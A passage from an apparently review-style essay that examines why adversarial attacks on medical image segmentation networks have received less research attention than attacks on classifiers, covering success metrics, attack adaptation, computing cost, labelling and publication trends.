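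These comparisons show whether research effort is proportional to use, but segmentation may deserve more or less than a proportional share. A false diagnosis is easier to use for fraud than a false outline, which could justify more work on classifiers. But tests on classifiers don't measure small errors in an outline, so even a proportional share could leave important questions about masks unanswered.

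### No single definition of success

Researchers have no agreed definition of a successful attack on a mask, which may make segmentation less attractive to study. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) come closest to saying so in *Robustifying deep networks for image segmentation*, where they write that most theory on robustness concerns classification and that segmentation is more complex because one perturbation has to change the labels of many pixels at once. It is an inference that the lack of a definition kept researchers away.

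Researchers disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Daza and colleagues required the Dice score to fall below half of the clean average, while Long and colleagues required an IoU below 0.5 for two kinds of prompt. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) calls its FGSM and PGD attacks on CLIPSeg, a model that outlines whatever a text phrase names, successful even though Dice and IoU fell only marginally. Those attacks would probably have failed by Daza and colleagues' criterion.

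Even the choice between Dice and IoU can change which attack looks stronger. Dong and colleagues attacked U-Nets for skin lesions and lungs with two versions of PGD, one designed to lower IoU and one to lower Dice. With perturbations limited to 8/255, each version lowered its target measure more than the other did.

| Attack lowers | Lesion IoU | Lesion Dice | Lung IoU | Lung Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
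| IoU | 0.073 | 0.193 | 0.136 | 0.283 |
| Dice | 0.082 | 0.140 | 0.152 | 0.246 |

For a single image this is impossible, because IoU = Dice / (2 − Dice). Averages over many images can rank attacks differently, but they still have to obey a limit. The curve of IoU against Dice bends upward, so the average IoU can't be lower than the IoU that corresponds to the average Dice. For lungs under the first attack, that minimum is

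0.283 / (2 − 0.283) = 0.165

and the reported IoU is 0.136. Dong and colleagues must therefore have averaged the two scores in different ways, for example by pooling all pixels for one of them. Their table can't settle which attack does more damage to a typical mask.

The lack of a definition of a successful attack is a weak explanation for why segmentation has been studied less than classification. It makes results hard to compare, but researchers can still carry out attacks, and most report how far the Dice score falls. Research on classifiers has grown quickly even though it also uses several measures, including accuracy, AUC and success rate.

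### A whole mask as the target

Ozbulak and colleagues identify two technical differences between attacking segmentation and attacking classification. The attacker targets a mask instead of one class, and the step size is harder to tune because thousands of pixels influence each step. They present these as problems they had to solve in designing their attack, not as reasons why others had avoided the subject.

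Experiments in the ASMA paper suggest that tuning the attack's settings is a small problem. The paper describes choosing them as "not a difficult task", since trying only three values of β gave good results. Tuning is also hardly a problem for PGD, whose step stays the same size however many pixels contribute to the loss. An untargeted attack doesn't need a target mask.

Liu and colleagues showed in 2019 that existing attacks need little change to work on segmentation. They replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with 1 − Dice in FGSM and two iterative versions of it, then attacked a three-dimensional U-Net that outlines brain tumours on MRI. (This appears to be an early version of the brain tumour study whose distillation defence Dong and colleagues list under 2021.) Each attack could change a voxel by up to 5% of the maximum intensity. The table shows the relative fall in Dice.

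| Attack | Whole tumour | Tumour core | Enhancing tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 26.7% | 30.5% | 44.6% |
| Iterative FGSM, ten steps | 47.5% | 58.3% | 65.6% |
| Targeted iterative FGSM | 35.0% | 43.8% | 45.4% |

The targeted version tried to make the network label the entire scan as one kind of tumour tissue. Liu and colleagues describe it as relatively ineffective, which fits the idea that forcing a chosen mask is harder. But they measured how far the output moved from the experts' masks, not how much of the scan received the chosen label. The difficulty of forcing a chosen mask could explain a shortage of targeted attacks, but not of segmentation attacks in general.

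### Computing time

The cost of attacking volumes and training on them is a plausible explanation that none of these authors give for the gap.

Dong and colleagues timed several attacks on the same collection of skin lesion photographs. PGD took 40 seconds against a classifier and 79 to 85 seconds against a U-Net, depending on the loss. AutoAttack, which researchers often use to test classifiers, took 1,464 seconds against the classifier, and Square Attack alone took 1,769. PGD took about twice as long against the U-Net as against the classifier, but still less than a seventeenth of the time AutoAttack took against the classifier. The two networks had different architectures, so not all of the difference between them is due to the task.

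These times are for flat images. Attacking volumes takes more computation, yet Liu and colleagues attacked a volumetric network in 2019, and Daza and colleagues tested ten tasks in 2021, though mostly with only five attack iterations. The extra computation seems to have limited how thoroughly researchers tested volumetric networks more than whether they tested them at all.

The types of image studied also suggest that computing time isn't the main reason. In the survey's tables, segmentation studies are more common on MRI and CT than on X-rays. If researchers avoided segmentation because volumes take too long to process, we would expect the reverse, since X-rays are flat. This argument isn't conclusive, because researchers can save time by attacking single slices of an MRI scan.

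### Attacks and benchmarks made for classifiers

Comparing a new defence with earlier ones requires standard tests, most of which were designed for classifiers. Dong and colleagues based their experimental settings on RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust classifiers. They attacked medical classifiers with FGSM, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack, SMIA, AutoAttack and Square Attack, but segmentation networks only with PGD. They could have used SMIA on these too, since Qi and colleagues had already used it against lung segmentation.

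*Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* cites a lack of time and space as its reason for leaving out segmentation. It studies the one-pixel attack, which changes a single pixel to alter a classifier's answer. The paper notes that few researchers have tried this on medical segmentation and leaves it to future work. The attack may also be less interesting for segmentation, because a pixel that flips a diagnosis might change only a small patch of a mask.

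A lack of tools can't have prevented basic experiments. Dong and colleagues write that the usual formula for an attack can be extended to other tasks by changing only the loss function. Liu and colleagues did this, and Dense Adversary Generation had been available for segmentation since 2017.

Segmentation networks are harder to evaluate thoroughly than classifiers, because an attack designed for classifiers can run on a segmentation network without working well. FAB-T failed completely when Daza and colleagues extended it to volumes, and SimBA did little damage to thyroid outlines within 500 queries. Researchers who study segmentation have to adapt each attack and check that it still works, while those who study classifiers can often use published code as it is. This is one of the better-supported explanations, although it is inferred from what researchers did, not from reasons they gave.

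### Labels for images and labels for pixels

A radiologist can label an X-ray as pneumonia in a few words, but drawing an outline takes much longer. A lack of these outlines, called masks, may explain why segmentation has been studied less than classification, though this is again an inference. Dong and colleagues note that labelling medical images can be extremely expensive, but they don't link this to the difference in how much the two tasks have been studied.

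The strongest evidence that segmentation has been studied less because it requires outlines comes from X-rays. Adversarial studies include segmentation least often when they use X-rays, and X-ray images labeled only by disease are available in large numbers. ChestX-ray14, one of the collections that Dong and colleagues used, has 112,120 images labeled for 14 chest diseases, so anyone can train a classifier on it without drawing an outline.

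But an attack study needs far fewer masks than a large classifier needs labels, and many masks are public. Liu and colleagues used brain scans from 283 people, with outlines drawn by neuroradiologists. Dong and colleagues had 21,165 chest X-rays with lung masks and used only 2,750 to save computing time.

Researchers who have segmentation masks may still prefer to attack a classifier. In *LatAtk*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a U-Net on public skin lesion masks until it reached a Dice score of about 0.90. They used the U-Net only to find the lesion in each image, so that they could restrict their perturbation to that area and fool a classifier.

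Disagreement between experts makes an attack's effect hard to judge mainly when the errors are small. Suppose two radiologists' outlines of the same nodule overlap with a Dice of 0.85. If an attack lowers a network's score against one radiologist's outline from 0.90 to 0.85, the network still matches that outline as well as the other radiologist does. A fall to 0.20 is too large to be explained by expert disagreement. Most published attacks aim for large falls, so disagreement has probably not discouraged them. It may have discouraged research on subtle errors, which a clinician is more likely to miss. Doctors also disagree about diagnoses, so classification has the same problem.

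### An easier story to tell

An attack that changes a classifier's output from "cancer" to "healthy" is obviously dangerous, but to show why a shifted outline matters, a researcher has to explain how a dose, a volume or an ejection fraction depends on it. Editors, reviewers and journalists may therefore respond more readily to attacks on classifiers.

Some published papers fit this idea. Ozbulak and colleagues open their segmentation paper with a picture of a flipped cancer diagnosis. Dong and colleagues stress misdiagnosis and insurance fraud, and say their benchmark is for "diagnosis models" although it also covers segmentation.

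These examples show how researchers introduce their work, but not why they chose it. Dong and colleagues say that Cui and colleagues, by contrast, worked on segmentation partly because it had received so little attention. The explanation remains a guess until someone tests it, for example by asking researchers about their choices or comparing how often journals accept the two kinds of study.

### Robustness under other names

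Researchers also study whether segmentation networks still work on images that come from a different scanner or hospital, or that contain blur or noise. This work addresses a similar question but involves no deliberate attacker, and counts of adversarial studies mostly exclude it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations may not resemble natural variation in medical images, and suggest studying motion and other MRI artefacts in future.

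The boundary between research on attacks and on defences isn't always clear. Chen and colleagues, for instance, presented their adversarial bias field as data augmentation. Dong and colleagues list the study as a defence, but someone who searched only for papers on "attacks" could miss it.

Counting studies that test segmentation models on new scanners and noisy images would raise the number of studies on the robustness of segmentation. It wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap with classification, because researchers test classifiers this way too.

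### Changes since 2018

Segmentation has been part of the field since its early years. The first systematic medical study, by Paschali and colleagues in 2018, covered both segmentation and classification. Dong and colleagues list seven attack studies for 2018 and 2019, four of which include segmentation, and 45 for 2020 to 2022, nine of which do. Segmentation studies increased, but classification studies increased much faster.

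Much of that growth involved X-rays. They appear in 2 of the 7 attack studies from the first two years and in 25 of the 45 from the next three. The COVID-19 pandemic probably contributed, because many researchers built classifiers to detect the disease on chest images. In one of the 2020 studies, Rahman and colleagues attacked nine deep learning applications for COVID-19.

The tables do not show the gap narrowing by 2024. Segmentation appears in 33% of the attack and defence entries combined from 2018 to 2020, and in 21% of those from 2021 to 2024. This difference could be due to chance, and the missing studies from 2023 and 2024 make the later figure less reliable.

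An introduction's claim that a subject is neglected is weaker evidence than a count of papers, because the claim helps to justify a new paper. In 2024, Malik and colleagues called the vulnerability of volumetric segmentation models "largely unexplored". By then, at least three other groups had attacked volumetric networks, and Hanif and colleagues had published an attack designed for volumes. The description was fair for comparisons between modern architectures but too strong for volumetric models as a whole.

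Work on both tasks has continued. In 2025, Lu and colleagues published their wavelet defence for segmentation, and the study of CLIPSeg extended attacks to text-guided medical segmentation, though it tested only one model and only white-box attacks. *LatAtk*, also from 2025, targets classifiers and discusses only one attack specific to medical segmentation, the one by Cui and colleagues. In 2026, Dietrich and McShannon added black-box attacks on ultrasound. These few papers can't show whether segmentation's share has changed since 2024. That would require a new count by the same method.

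The range of experiments has widened. Ozbulak and colleagues attacked two U-Nets that segment photographs in 2019, and Malik and colleagues compared six volumetric networks on four collections of scans in 2024. Defences that don't require retraining have progressed more slowly. Dong and colleagues describe research on cleaning images before segmentation as "still lacking".
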